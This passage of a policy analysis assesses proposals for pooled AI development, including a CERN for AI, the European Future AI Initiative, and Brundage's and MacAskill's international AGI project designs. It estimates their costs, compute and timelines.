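The efficiency and standstill figures are assumptions that neither the Forethought note nor the Gladstone report measures. To break even, the project needs to be 44% as efficient as the leading company after a six-month standstill, and 89% after a twelve-month one.

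The one-month gain in the middle of the table would disappear if merging added a 20% chance of an attack that stopped work for six months, because the expected loss would be 1.2 months. The table also leaves out improvements in methods, which could cut the 13-month gain to eight months. If the merged project were also half as efficient, the gain would fall to four months, and a six-month standstill would then put the project almost two months behind.

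Subtracting the whole standstill may overstate the delay, because builders could keep installing chips while researchers moved. The government could also merge the companies in stages, letting the leading one work undisturbed until the others had joined. But a standstill would lose more progress if AI was already speeding up research.

Earlier mergers could provide some evidence on efficiency. In April 2023 Google combined its two main AI labs, Google Brain and DeepMind. Its internal records might show how much experimental work stopped, how long teams took to adopt the same software, and whether output per chip had risen or fallen a year later. Google already owned both labs, so a government would probably find it harder to merge competitors.

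The government could run a trial to get a rough idea of how long the standstill would last. It could vet 50 volunteers from two companies, move them to a secure site, ask them to repeat a training run that one of the companies had recently completed, and compare their time with the original team's. Merging thousands of people would probably take longer, so if the trial group lost six months, a full merger would need to be very efficient to save any time.

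## The Centre for Future Generations' CERN for AI

Two reports from the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a think tank in Brussels, explain how Europe could build a pooled AI project. Hadshar and Davidson considered merging companies that already lead the field, but Europe has no such companies, so it would have to build most of the project from scratch. *CERN for AI* (Juijn, Pataki and colleagues, September 2024) works out what a European laboratory would need and cost. *Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025) sets out a plan for running it.

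The idea was several years old. Times Higher Education's *Scientists split as Europe paves way for 'Cern of AI'* (2020) reported that the European Commission wanted a central AI research hub and that scientists disagreed about whether one organisation could fill that role. Commission president Ursula von der Leyen revived the idea in July 2024 by proposing a European AI Research Council to "pool all of our resources" as CERN does.

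CFG's claim about speed concerns how soon Europe would develop advanced AI, not how soon the world would. Reddel and Pataki (2024), in *Why EU's AI development needs a CERN moment*, write that Europe needs large cross-border investments to catch up with the United States and China. They argue that the best AI chips cost more than any one European company or country can afford, and that existing EU programmes are too small. The stated goal in both CFG reports is not AGI but trustworthy general-purpose AI, meaning systems that can do many kinds of task and that people have good reason to rely on.

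### What €31.5 billion would buy

Juijn and colleagues ask for €30–35 billion over three years. They want one central site for researchers, because skilled people are scarce and learn from one another. One to five computing sites could go wherever there was enough land and reliable clean power. Together, these would hold some 200,000 Nvidia GB200 superchips, each containing two B200 AI chips. A B200 does about two and a half times as much arithmetic per second as an H100, so the laboratory would have the equivalent of about a million H100s.

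| Item | Cost | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| GB200 superchips | €13 billion | 200,000 at €65,000 each |
| Networking | €5 billion | Adds 28% to the chip price within racks and 15% between them |
| Buildings, cooling and power equipment | €6.5 billion | €14 million per megawatt, for 470 megawatts |
| Staff | €4.5 billion | 3,000 people at €500,000 a year |
| Electricity | €1.5 billion | €0.07 per kilowatt-hour |
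| Other operations | €1 billion | Maintenance and administration |
| Total | €31.5 billion | |

Two of these figures don't follow from the assumptions. Electricity would cost about €0.9 billion at the price and usage that Juijn and colleagues give, and networking would cost about €5.6 billion. The errors cancel, so the total is still about right.

Juijn and colleagues justify the number of chips by comparing it with American companies' plans. OpenAI and xAI expected campuses of 100,000 GB200s by 2025, and Google DeepMind had ordered at least 400,000. Juijn and colleagues add that if the laboratory split its chips among five campuses, each could still train a model as large as those the leading companies were then developing. This claim holds up well, because one campus running for 100 days at 40% utilisation, as Berg and Ho assume, could do about 7 × 10²⁶ operations, more than xAI used for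 Grok 4.

### From money to chips

There is strong evidence that existing programmes are too small. In 2024 the eight supercomputers of EuroHPC, the EU's shared supercomputing programme, had about 32,000 AI chips in total, mostly from older generations. Microsoft was reportedly aiming for 1.8 million by the end of that year. The EU had also started an "AI Factories" programme, but capped spending on computers at €400 million per site, enough for about 5,000 GB200s. Another scheme divided less than €100 million among 16 countries that wanted to train models in their own languages.

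The claim that no single country could afford the laboratory is weaker. The full budget is about €10.5 billion a year, or roughly 0.25% of Germany's GDP. The United States spent a larger share of its GDP on the Manhattan Project at the project's peak. Germany could pay for the laboratory alone if its government wanted it enough. Pooling makes the cost easier for each country to accept, but many governments then have to agree before the laboratory can buy chips.

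Juijn and colleagues consider it unrealistic to take the money from the ordinary EU budget. They suggest that member states borrow together, as they did on a much larger scale during the pandemic, or that governments and companies share the cost.

### From chips to trustworthy AI

Juijn and colleagues give three reasons for wanting so many chips. Larger models trained on more data perform better, researchers want to work where computing power is plentiful, and a well-equipped laboratory can test several ideas at once. They write that testing ideas one after another would probably be too slow for Europe to catch up.

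Research on scaling supports the first reason well, but chips alone don't make a laboratory competitive. Juijn and colleagues concede that American companies have more experience, years of secret improvements to their methods, and infrastructure that will remain superior. They also include a chart in which small investments return almost nothing and large ones return a lot. Its numbers are illustrative, so it isn't evidence that €30 billion would be enough.

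Because of the American advantages, Juijn and colleagues advise Europe not to compete on the companies' current methods. They want the laboratory to run three to ten research programmes on approaches that companies neglect. One programme might combine neural networks with formal logic, another might look for designs that researchers can mathematically prove safe, and a third might study the inner workings of existing models. The laboratory could still train large models like those on the market, partly to earn money and gain experience.

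This advice changes what would count as success. A laboratory that copied American methods might catch up without producing anything more trustworthy, while one that bet on neglected methods might make an important safety discovery even if its own models stayed years behind. Juijn and colleagues hope a new method would make models more trustworthy and also help Europe catch up without outspending anyone.

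Petropoulos and colleagues expect most of the programmes to fail, and suggest that a success rate of around 10% would be enough. If ten programmes each had an independent 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 65%. With three programmes, it would be 27%. The laboratory's portfolio is small enough that its members could easily fund all of it and get no breakthrough.

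Both reports cite historical examples as evidence that public research can produce breakthroughs. Tim Berners-Lee invented the World Wide Web at CERN, and American defence research led to the internet and GPS. But CERN was not founded to invent the web, and Juijn and colleagues say that most of the internet's economic benefits went to other parts of the world. These examples show that public research can produce important technologies, but not that it can deliver a particular one by a particular year.

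### Running the laboratory like ARPA

Petropoulos and colleagues base their design on ARPA, the American defence research agency now called DARPA. The agency gives programme directors a budget and an ambitious goal, then lets them pay outside teams to pursue that goal with little interference. CFG's laboratory would run many programmes this way, but would use in-house teams for sensitive work and for training large models.

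The plan includes protections against bureaucracy. Programme directors would report directly to the laboratory's leaders, who couldn't add layers of management without permission from a board of member governments. The board would decide major strategic questions and stay out of daily work. The laboratory could also set its own salaries, which Petropoulos and colleagues consider essential for hiring AI researchers.

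These measures address a common worry that large public AI centres could become slow, expensive institutions that few people can use. Matteo Cinelli, a computer scientist at Sapienza University of Rome, gave this warning in *‘Cern for AI’ seen as a positive step* (Hogan, 2025). He was discussing the Commission's plan for large public computing centres, which von der Leyen had also compared to CERN.

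There isn't much evidence yet that the ARPA model would prevent this in Europe. Petropoulos and colleagues say it is too early to judge its two best-known European versions, Britain's ARIA and Germany's SPRIN-D. They also say DARPA itself became much less effective as its bureaucracy grew.

Another difference from DARPA could make CFG's laboratory less agile. Its programmes would share chips, networks and buildings, which would take up about 78% of its budget. DARPA's directors can spend their budgets without waiting for one another, but the laboratory's directors would need its leaders to give them time on the same machines. A director who wanted every chip for three months would hold up all the other programmes.

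### A timetable with few dates

Juijn and colleagues want the laboratory's infrastructure to compete with that of leading companies by 2026, and they give costs for 2025 to 2028. They say it should choose its leaders first, but give no dates for when it would finish hiring, open its sites or release a model. Petropoulos and colleagues are more cautious. They want a laboratory that could "one day" advance the frontier, even if it doesn't at first. Each of its programmes would have three months to refine its plan and would then run for five to seven years, so one that started in 2026 would end between 2031 and 2033.

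The 2026 target would have been hard to meet even with immediate political support. Petropoulos and colleagues recommend setting up the laboratory as a Joint Undertaking, an EU legal form for research partnerships between governments and companies. They point out that EuroHPC, another Joint Undertaking, was operating ten months after the Commission proposed it. If the Commission had proposed the laboratory in January 2025, it could have existed by November. If its data centres had then taken 18 months to build, they would have opened in May 2027.

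EuroHPC's experience also suggests that CFG's laboratory could struggle to recruit. Petropoulos and colleagues quote the European Court of Auditors, which reported in its review of 2023 that EuroHPC had managed to recruit only 21 more people, bringing its staff to 36. EuroHPC blamed a shortage of administrators and the difficulty of finding specialists. CFG's laboratory would need 3,000 people, and some of the best could earn millions at American companies.

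The original CERN took longer to set up. Seifert, in *All sounds good except when you look*, counts almost four and a half years from the December 1949 speech that proposed it to ratification of its convention by all 12 founding states. Petropoulos and colleagues reject CERN's legal form for the AI laboratory partly because negotiating a new treaty organisation would take too long.

The Commission's own plan for public computing centres has also moved slowly. Von der Leyen announced the €20 billion programme of "gigafactories" in February 2025. Techzine's *EU’s €20B AI gigafactory plan faces growing backlash* reported in early 2026 that the Commission still hadn't formally launched it.

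CFG would address the risk of delay mainly through its choice of leaders. Reddel and Pataki's *Why the Commission must think bigger on CERN for AI* calls late infrastructure a "chronic problem within the EU" and proposes hiring someone from industry who has built large AI clusters. It also proposes recruiting well-known scientists to attract others, as Britain's AI Safety Institute did, and a chair who could keep the support of many governments. Well-known scientists could help attract the first few dozen hires, but it's less clear that they could attract thousands, or that a talented chair could make governments agree any faster.

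### How far behind the laboratory would start

CFG's costing was a good forecast of how much computing power a leading company would soon have. If the laboratory had opened at the end of 2025 with all its chips, it would have had about as much computing power as Anthropic and about 60% as much as OpenAI.

A short delay would have undone much of that. OpenAI was on course for the equivalent of 7 million H100s at the end of 2026, so a laboratory that opened then with 1 million would have had one-seventh as much computing power. That is a gap of 17 months at fourfold growth a year. A year later, with the same chips, the laboratory would have been 29 months behind.

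The gap grows because the budget pays for the chips only once. To stay 17 months behind, the laboratory would have to quadruple its computing power every year too. If each euro bought 49% more computing power every year, in line with Epoch AI's figure for chips, the laboratory would have to follow its first €24.5 billion of hardware with about €49 billion more the next year and €130 billion the year after. Its whole three-year budget is about as much as Amazon expects to invest in two months of 2026.

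Petropoulos and colleagues recognise part of this problem, saying that the first €35 billion can't support the laboratory indefinitely and that AI chips last about four years on average. They want members to make long-term commitments, as CERN's do, and they expect extra income from licensing models and renting out spare chips. But replacing the chips on a fixed budget would not let the laboratory catch up. After four years, the same money would buy about five times as much computing power, while OpenAI would have 16 times as much as before even if its growth slowed to a doubling each year.

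The gap in research compute would be smaller than the gap in chips, because a new laboratory would have few customers and could use nearly all of its chips for research. If serving users still took half of OpenAI's compute in 2026, OpenAI would have three and a half times as much research compute as the laboratory, a gap of 11 months. The laboratory would also lack OpenAI's unpublished methods, and that could easily put it further behind.

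*A CERN for AI is a distraction* (2026), a LessWrong post that argues for international limits on AI instead, is similarly pessimistic. In the comments, the writer predicts that a new European laboratory would stay two or three model generations behind unless the leading companies paused. The writer doesn't explain the estimate, but a laboratory with a fixed stock of chips could fall that far behind.

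Petropoulos and colleagues responded to the objection that Europe couldn't compete with American spending. A week before their report came out, OpenAI and its partners had announced that they would invest $100 billion in Stargate. Petropoulos and colleagues pointed to DeepSeek, a Chinese company that had just had a striking success with relatively few resources. They also argued that more progress was coming from training pretrained models to reason, which gave newcomers an opening. They still thought money and computing power mattered, but didn't think the richest developer would necessarily win.

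Juijn and Petropoulos, who co-wrote the report, have since emphasised the opposite danger. *Europe 2031*, a scenario they published with several co-authors in June 2026, describes how Europe could lose its influence over the next five years. According to its summary, Europe misjudged its ability to catch up and wrongly took DeepSeek's success as proof that catching up was cheap and that compute hardly mattered. This doesn't contradict the 2025 report, but it makes DeepSeek a much weaker reason for optimism.

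### Whether new methods need so many chips

The laboratory might not need 200,000 superchips at the start if its main goal is to find new ways of making AI trustworthy. Juijn and colleagues mention an ARIA programme that is looking for AI designs with mathematical guarantees of safety. It received £59 million, about 0.2% of the laboratory's budget. Petropoulos and colleagues would reserve at least 25% of the laboratory's resources, or almost €8 billion, for foundational research of this kind.

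Researchers might need a few thousand chips to find out whether a new method works, and hundreds of thousands to build a competitive product with it. Chips bought in 2026 would typically wear out around 2030, before even a five-year programme had finished. If the laboratory waited two years to buy most of its hardware, it could get about 2.2 times as much computing power for the same money.

Max Reddel, who worked on both reports, described something like this approach to Hogan, with high-risk research investments followed by scaling up the most promising ones. The 2025 report includes part of this approach. New programmes would have to defend their plans before getting full funding, and outside experts would review them at agreed checkpoints. But Petropoulos and colleagues want members to commit most of the initial money in advance, so that the laboratory can hire people and buy equipment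 with confidence.

There are good reasons to buy some of the chips early. Some methods show their full advantage only in large training runs, so a small test could lead researchers to abandon a good idea. Juijn and colleagues also think that further progress in understanding how models work internally will require a lot of compute, and that leading researchers won't join a laboratory without it. One campus of 40,000 GB200s might be enough for this. It would cost about €5 billion, and the members could decide on the other four campuses after seeing some results.

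Juijn and colleagues argue that buying everything at once is less risky than it looks, because the laboratory could rent out chips it didn't need. Renting them out would have worked well in early 2026, when rental prices were rising. It would have recovered some of the money, but it wouldn't have improved Europe's own models.

The Centre also describes a case in which the laboratory would need fewer chips for training. If companies released open models as good as the best closed ones, it would make less sense for Europe to build its own from scratch. The laboratory could adapt the open models and study how to make them safer. It would start much closer to the frontier but depend on foreign companies continuing to publish their work.

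### Whether CERN is the right model

Elliot Jones, a senior researcher at the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British organisation that studies AI and data, objects to using CERN as an argument for size. He told Hogan that Europe created CERN so that countries could work together on fundamental science, not just to pool resources and build ever larger facilities. Jones thinks a CERN for AI should help people adopt AI responsibly, in ways that benefit them, and shouldn't join a race to train bigger models in the name of "sovereignty".

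Jones is right about CERN's purpose, but CERN achieved it through large shared facilities. Chatham House describes CERN as an effort to pool expertise and resources on a scale no single country could manage. Seifert's history also supports part of CFG's argument. Edoardo Amaldi, the Italian physicist who Seifert says did most of the work of creating CERN, had watched talented colleagues leave for better-funded American laboratories. CFG has the same worry about AI researchers, more than 13% of whom leave for the United States after graduate school in Europe.

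The comparison with CERN is less convincing for catching up. Juijn and colleagues say that CERN employs about 70% of the world's leading particle physicists, whereas a new AI laboratory would have to compete for staff with several richer companies. Delay would also matter more for the AI laboratory, because a model released two years late may have few customers, while a particle measurement made two years late is still just as true.

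CERN is a better precedent for the search for trustworthy AI. A method for making AI systems reliable would still be valuable if it arrived late, as long as it came before companies built systems too dangerous to release without it. The laboratory wouldn't have to match those companies' spending to find it. If the laboratory published the method, American companies could use it, and people outside Europe could benefit even if no European model ever caught up.

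Some of the disagreement is about what the laboratory should do. The LessWrong discussion cites a Simon Institute count of 14 prominent proposals and three existing projects that had used the name "CERN for AI". Some would train frontier models, while others would test models for safety or give European researchers more computing power. Kimmo Koski, who runs Finland's national scientific computing centre, told Hogan that Europe should make better use of what it already has, including EuroHPC. EuroHPC's 32,000 chips in 2024 were far too few to compete with OpenAI, but they could help hospitals, universities and small companies use existing models without waiting for a new laboratory.

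## The European Future AI Initiative and other European plans of 2026

On 2 December 2026, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI), a joint AI laboratory supported by the European Commission. Its starting fund is more than €1 billion, roughly a thirtieth of what CFG had asked for. The French president's office said in its announcement, *Europe Launches EFAI* (Élysée, 2026), that the laboratory will be a nonprofit that practises open science.

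Two groups of prominent Europeans had published broader plans in September and October. Neither group wanted to stake Europe's position on a single laboratory.

### Money, computers and a start date

EFAI's private founders have committed €800 million over five years. They include the chipmaker AMD and Schwarz Digits, the technology arm of the German company that owns Lidl. The member countries also plan to give the laboratory 100 million GPU-hours a year on public computers for five years. A GPU-hour is one AI chip running for one hour. If renting a chip costs €2 an hour, this computing time is worth €200 million a year. Over five years, it would roughly double the value of the starting fund.

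The laboratory will be a European Digital Infrastructure Consortium (EDIC), a legal form that lets three or more EU countries run a digital project together. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* reports that it is expected to start operating in the second quarter of 2027, four to seven months after the launch. EuroHPC took ten months from proposal to operation. EFAI could be quicker because it can start on existing computers instead of waiting for new data centres.

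The initiative will still have to hire people. If €1 billion has to last five years and all of it goes on staff, EFAI could employ 400 people at the €500,000 a year each that CFG assumed, compared with the 3,000 CFG wanted.

### What the founders say about speed

The founders justify pooling more by scale than by speed. They want to keep talented researchers in Europe, produce new startups and strengthen Europe's "technological sovereignty", which Telecompaper describes as relying less on American and Chinese providers. The most concrete promise about speed comes from the Commission, which says it will fast-track the approvals that the EDIC needs.

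They also say that no single European country or company could assemble the necessary computing power, money, data and talent. This is doubtful for money and computing power. €200 million a year is about 0.005% of Germany's GDP, and the French AI company Mistral raised €1.7 billion in one funding round in 2025. JUPITER, a supercomputer paid for by Germany and EuroHPC, has about 24,000 AI chips, more than twice as many as EFAI's computing hours would require. The claim is more plausible for talent, because researchers who wouldn't move to a national laboratory might join a European one.

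On the same day, Mistral, Airbus, BMW and five other companies pledged to speed up AI development in Europe, according to Euronews' *Eight European groups join forces at Paris Tech Creators summit* (2026). Their projects could generate up to an estimated €150 billion a year in economic value, but that figure doesn't measure how many months Europe would gain.

### Beyond large language models

EFAI's founders want to look "beyond large language models", the text-predicting systems behind products such as ChatGPT. Le Fil IA's *Sept pays européens lancent à Paris l'initiative EFAI* (2026), an AI-written summary of a FrenchWeb article, mentions models of the physical world as one example. Such a model might learn to predict how a stack of boxes will fall when a robot pulls one out.

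The founders say they made this choice because some research takes too long to pay off for venture capitalists to fund it alone, yet needs more computing power and engineering than a university can provide. Investors are somewhat more patient than that. World Labs, an American startup working on models of the physical world, raised $230 million in 2024. But EFAI wouldn't have to turn its research into a product within a few years, as a startup usually does.

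The founders are right that a pooled laboratory could search for new methods much faster than European universities working separately. Suppose that testing a new kind of model takes 1,000 GPUs for two weeks, or 336,000 GPU-hours. EFAI could run about 300 such tests a year, while a university group with 100 GPUs could run two or three.

### 11,400 GPUs

A year has 8,760 hours, so 100 million GPU-hours a year equals about 11,400 GPUs running continuously. CFG's design had 200,000 superchips with two GPUs each, or 400,000 GPUs, about 35 times as many.

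The ratio of 35 compares numbers of chips. The difference in computing power could be much larger, because CFG specified Nvidia's B200, while the countries' public computers contain chips of several generations. The table shows how much the type of chip matters. Its last column assumes that EFAI uses a whole year's hours for a single training run and that the chips run at 40% of their peak speed.

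| If all of EFAI's hours are on | Equivalent in H100s | Computing power of CFG's design compared with EFAI's | One year's hours as a share of Grok 4's training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100s (released 2020) | 3,600 | 280 times | 9% |
| H100s (released 2022) | 11,400 | 88 times | 29% |
| B200s (released 2024) | 28,500 | 35 times | 72% |

So even with the newest of these chips, EFAI couldn't repeat xAI's 2025 training run in a year. With H100s, it could train a model the size of GPT-4 about seven times.

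EFAI could also use its hours unevenly, running 42,000 GPUs for 100 days and none for the rest of the year, if the public computing centres agreed to clear their machines. That would take computing time from other scientists. The 11,400 GPUs it would use if it spread its hours evenly equal more than a third of the 32,000 AI chips that EuroHPC had in 2024, although Europe has added computers since then.

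EFAI might be able to test any promising method it finds at a larger scale in one of the EU's planned gigafactories. Each was to have around 100,000 chips, according to the European Commission's *EU launches InvestAI initiative* (2025). The Commission opened the competition to build them in July 2026. eWeek's *EU Launches €10B Public Funding Push for Seven AI Gigafactories* reports that the Commission expects to choose the winners in early 2027 and that sites should open within 18 months of signing contracts. If the winners sign in March 2027, the gigafactories should be running by September 2028, more than three and a half years after the Commission announced them.

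### How a new method could save time

EFAI can't catch up by training larger models. If OpenAI used half of its projected 7 million H100-equivalents to serve users at the end of 2026, it would still have about 300 times as much compute for research as EFAI would get from 11,400 H100s. If compute grows fourfold a year, that gap equals more than four years of growth.

A new method could save time by using chips more efficiently. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, a method that achieved the same result with a tenth of the compute would save about a year.

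But finding such a method wouldn't necessarily help Europe catch up. Because EFAI practises open science, OpenAI could read about the method and use it on 300 times as many chips. AGI might arrive up to a year earlier, and Europe would still be as far behind.

For Europe to catch up, the new method would have to make scale matter less. Suppose that with current methods, each tenfold increase in compute adds 10 points to a test score. OpenAI's 300-fold advantage then adds about 25 points. If each tenfold increase added only 2 points under the new method, the same advantage would add about 5. This could happen if something other than chips limited progress, such as how many hours robots had practised in the real world.

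Nobody knows whether such a method exists. EFAI might instead find one that helps more at larger scale, which would favour the companies with the most chips.

How much time a new method would save also depends on when others would have found it. If American companies would have found the same method 18 months later, EFAI could bring AGI forward by at most 18 months. At the 10% success rate that CFG considered acceptable, a research programme's expected gain would be less than two months, and the gain would be zero if AGI turned out not to need the method.

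### Buying access to foreign AI

*A Transformative AI Strategy for Europe* (2026) focuses more on whether Europeans can use the most capable AI than on whether Europe builds it. Experts worked on the strategy from May to September without funding from companies, governments or EU institutions. It argues that Europe needs guaranteed access to frontier AI, either from foreign companies or by developing its own. It covers both routes but concentrates on foreign AI because a successful European frontier project would have "extremely high costs".

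Buying an American system is probably the fastest way for Europeans to start using AGI. If an American company sold its system in Europe and America on the same day, Europe would have no delay. A European laboratory two years behind the frontier would deliver the same abilities two years later.

Europe could still lose access if a company kept its strongest system for its own use or the American government forbade exports. *A Nobel laureate and a former EU commissioner* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the strategy's response, which includes an alliance of willing countries that would exploit Europe's hold on parts of the AI supply chain. The main example is ASML, the Dutch company that makes the lithography machines used for advanced chips. A threat to withhold these machines might persuade the United States to keep selling AI to Europe. But carrying out the threat would hurt chip production and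 might delay AI for everyone, including Europe.

### Fifteen per cent of a growing total

Stanciuc reports that the strategy also aims to raise Europe's share of the world's AI data centre capacity from about 5% to 15% by 2030. If about 16 million H100-equivalents were running worldwide at the end of 2025, a 5% share would have been about 800,000, which is fewer than Anthropic alone had.

Tripling Europe's share of the world's capacity would take much more than tripling its number of chips. To do it in four years, Europe would have to multiply its capacity each year by a factor about 32% larger than the world's. If the world's capacity doubled each year, Europe's would have to grow 2.6-fold a year, reaching 48 times its current size.

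The planned gigafactories would contribute little to this. Seven sites with 100,000 B200s each would have the equivalent of 1.75 million H100s. If the world's stock doubled every year from the end of 2025, it would pass 500 million by the end of 2030, and Europe's 15% would be about 77 million. Even if newer chips made the gigafactories four times as powerful, they would provide only about 9% of that. Nearly all the rest would have to come from private investors.

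With a 15% share, Europe would have the computing power it would reach 19 months later with a 5% share, assuming the same yearly doubling. But the target covers capacity throughout Europe, which many companies would own and use separately. They could use the chips in ways that would not bring a European AGI any closer, such as running a German carmaker's factories or serving an American AI company's European customers.

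The group says Europe has to make the main decisions this year, but construction times only partly support that deadline. A company could start a large data centre in 2028 and still open it in 2030. Power plants are a better reason to hurry. If a large gas plant takes as long in Europe as Harris and Harris found it does in the United States, one approved today would miss the 2030 target.

### The54's letter and the next EU budget

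In October, The54, a coalition of entrepreneurs and scientists, published *Europe cannot sleep through the AI revolution* (2026), an open letter asking the EU's national leaders and the presidents of the European Council and the Commission for broader investment. The coalition is named for 27 entrepreneurs and 27 scientists, although it has 59 members.

They want the EU and its members to jointly fund several "flagship" research institutions, modelled on the ELLIS Institutes, which are existing European AI research centres. Having several institutions would keep the variety of research that Hadshar and Davidson fear a merger would lose. But the institutions would have to divide the available chips, so none could test its best idea at the scale that one pooled laboratory could.

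Much of the letter concerns companies. Its signatories want one set of rules that would let a company operate in every EU country, more investment from pension funds and insurers, and easier access to data. These changes could help European companies grow faster without pooling research.

The signatories say that Europe's gap with its rivals is widening every quarter, which is plausible for computing power. If a European developer doubled its computing power each year while the leading American company quadrupled its own, the European developer would fall about six weeks further behind every quarter.

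The signatories are less convincing about the deadline. EU governments are negotiating the 2028–2034 budget, and the signatories warn that anything left out of it "will not exist before 2035". Yet seven weeks after the letter, EFAI's founders announced a laboratory that they expect to open before that budget begins, with most of its initial funding from private partners. Joint borrowing could also provide money outside the ordinary budget.

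The bigger problem is that money from the new budget can't arrive before 2028. If the EU immediately spent it on a large data centre, the centre would open around 2030, the year Aschenbrenner forecast for superintelligence. The signatories also want the EU to spend its current IT budgets on European AI providers, which would give those companies more income without waiting for the next budget.

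## International projects meant to lead the field: Brundage and Forethought

The planned European laboratories would have too few chips to lead the field. An international project that included the United States could have enough, and two authors have described one in detail. Miles Brundage, who had recently left OpenAI, sketched a "CERN for AI" in December 2024 in *My recent lecture at Berkeley*. The philosopher William MacAskill drafted a treaty for an American-led project in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). Both want the project to get far enough ahead that it can pause for safety work when necessary.

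A project can get ahead by outrunning its rivals (building better AI than they can) or by restraining them (getting them to stop or slow down). To outrun them, it has to be faster than the best company would have been, but restraining them requires no gain in speed. Suppose a project trains exactly the models that the leading company would have trained, on the same dates, while a treaty forbids everyone else to go beyond today's models. The project's lead would grow by a year every year, or by six months every year if it worked at half the company's pace.

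Brundage relies mainly on outrunning and MacAskill mainly on restraint, though each uses some of both.

### Brundage's four steps

The Centre for Future Generations wanted a new European laboratory, but Brundage uses the name "CERN for AI" for a civilian effort that pools the resources of many countries and existing companies, possibly at many sites. It would start small and become the leading developer over time. He describes four steps, which would overlap in practice:

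1. Members design and build highly secure chips and data centres, which government experts regularly try to break into.
2. Members work together on safety. Companies test one another's models, use AI systems to do safety research, and agree on how much risk to accept.
3. Members combine computing power, engineers and secret methods to build AI well beyond human level.
4. Members share the results with the world, for instance through remote access to the best systems and free release of weaker ones.

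Brundage says the United States would have to join early, and he would like it to lead. He also wants the other "Five Eyes" countries, which share intelligence with it (Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand), and countries essential for making chips, such as Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands. He hopes every country will eventually join, and thinks China might if the security work goes well and the members are open about it. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, considers a joint US-China project neither feasible nor desirable, because frontier AI has much more military value than particle physics and spies would try to steal it.

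Brundage expects pooling to speed up AI capabilities only at the third step. He puts that step late because thieves would probably take any advances the members made before securing their sites. He gives no dates, but building the secure data centres alone would probably take about two years. The companies would keep developing AI in the meantime, so the early steps wouldn't delay AGI much, but AGI could arrive before the members had pooled anything.

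### How companies would hand over their chips

No company wants to be the first to contribute its computing power. Brundage suggests that companies take turns. Company A would give the collaboration 1% of its computing power, company B would do the same, A would raise its share to 3%, and so on. They could also sign a contract that binds nobody until enough others have signed. He thinks that if the members design the process well, no single step will create a major commercial or military risk for any of them.

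Epoch AI's figures for the end of 2025 allow a rough test of this. The five leading American laboratories had computing power equivalent to about 6.1 million H100s, including OpenAI's 1.7 million. The table assumes that all five join, that their shares triple each round, and that compute grows fourfold a year.

| Share each company gives | Collaboration's H100-equivalents | What OpenAI keeps | Growth each company loses |
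|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 61,000 | 1.68 million | 3 days |
| 3% | 183,000 | 1.65 million | 8 days |
| 9% | 550,000 | 1.55 million | 25 days |
| 27% | 1.65 million | 1.24 million | Almost 3 months |
| 81% | 4.9 million | 0.32 million | 14 months |

Brundage is right about the early rounds, which would set each company back less than a month. The collaboration would overtake OpenAI's own operation once each company had given about 22%. But a company that gave 81% would be 14 months behind where it would otherwise have been, and could not easily recover if the others broke their promises.

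By the last round, the collaboration would have about 15 times as much compute as OpenAI had kept, equal to a lead of almost two years. Nine months of that lead would come from the collaboration being faster than OpenAI would have been alone. The other 14 months would come from OpenAI giving up its chips, which is a form of restraint. Pooling would gain only the nine months against China or a company that never joined.

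A single large holdout would make the process much harder. If OpenAI stayed out, the other four companies would have to give up 39% of their chips just to match it, and each would fall further behind OpenAI with every round. They could make their promises conditional on OpenAI joining, but then OpenAI could block the whole arrangement. Brundage also expects the companies to need special permission under competition law, which would take more time.

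### Whether pooling would speed up the work

Brundage thinks progress, though already fast, would accelerate at the third step, partly because the collaboration could move computing power from automated safety research to capabilities. But that would only make the collaboration faster than it was during its second step. Companies that had never moved their chips to safety research would have no such slowdown to reverse.

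His argument about scale is better. Each company has much less than half the relevant computing power, so a pooled project could train a much more capable model, though he expects capability to grow less than computing power. He also observes that companies' publications often surprise their competitors, which suggests each company knows things the others don't.

Brundage's plan for security conflicts with that gain from sharing. He wants to try dividing up the collaboration's secrets so that a leaker or a departing member couldn't take all of them, but the more it divides them, the less its teams can learn from one another. He accepts that this might go too far, for example by making it impossible for outsiders to trust the collaboration. It would then have to rely on its computing power to stay ahead.

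Brundage thinks China could compete with the West on chips within several years. Even if it did, he expects the collaboration to get more from the same amount of compute, because it would draw on researchers from around the world and release only some of their ideas. China would have a smaller pool of talent and whatever ideas it could steal. His argument is plausible, but it depends on the collaboration keeping its methods secret.

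Brundage concedes that the project could become a huge, ineffective bureaucracy ("It could be!"). He would leave jobs such as chip design to companies that do them better, avoid voting rules that favour the lowest common denominator, and plan in advance how to close the collaboration if it failed. He also worries that a member with a secret AI project could vote to slow the collaboration down while it caught up. He suggests letting randomly selected people make some decisions.

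In *AI #94*, an issue of his AI newsletter, Zvi Mowshowitz lists slowness, bureaucracy and the question of who would pay among the well-known objections to such proposals. He still thinks people should work the proposals out in enough detail to judge them.

Brundage is less definite about restraint. He says competing with the collaboration might or might not be illegal, depending on how far the collaboration had progressed. At first there might be no law against it, and members would monitor outsiders through surveillance and espionage. If safety research took too long, the collaboration could slow down, but only as long as its lead over those outsiders allowed.

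He relies more on restraint when he compares his idea with the Baruch Plan, the failed American proposal of 1946 to put atomic energy under international control. He hopes AI will be different partly because so few companies can make advanced chips and the equipment for them. ASML, for example, is the only maker of one essential machine. This concentration would help the members withhold chips from a rival, but it wouldn't make the collaboration faster.

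### MacAskill's "Intelsat for AGI"

Forethought published MacAskill's note in January 2026 as work in progress, and he doesn't currently plan to pursue that line of research. He tries to be concrete, though he expects to get many of the details wrong. He sets a high bar for AGI, which must do essentially every economically useful task that people can do, and do it more cheaply.

He models his AGI project on Intelsat, the organisation that the United States and its allies founded in 1964 to own a global network of communications satellites. The project's founders would be the Five Eyes countries, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Other countries and very large companies could join later. He leaves Taiwan out of the founding group to make China more likely to join.

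The United States would own 52% of the project, and the other eight founders would own 15% between them. Another 10% would go to countries that follow the project's rules, and the remaining 23% would be for sale. Most decisions would need a simple majority of votes, so the United States could make them alone. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), the introduction to a group of related papers, presents this arrangement as a way to make the plan more acceptable to Washington and less bureaucratic.

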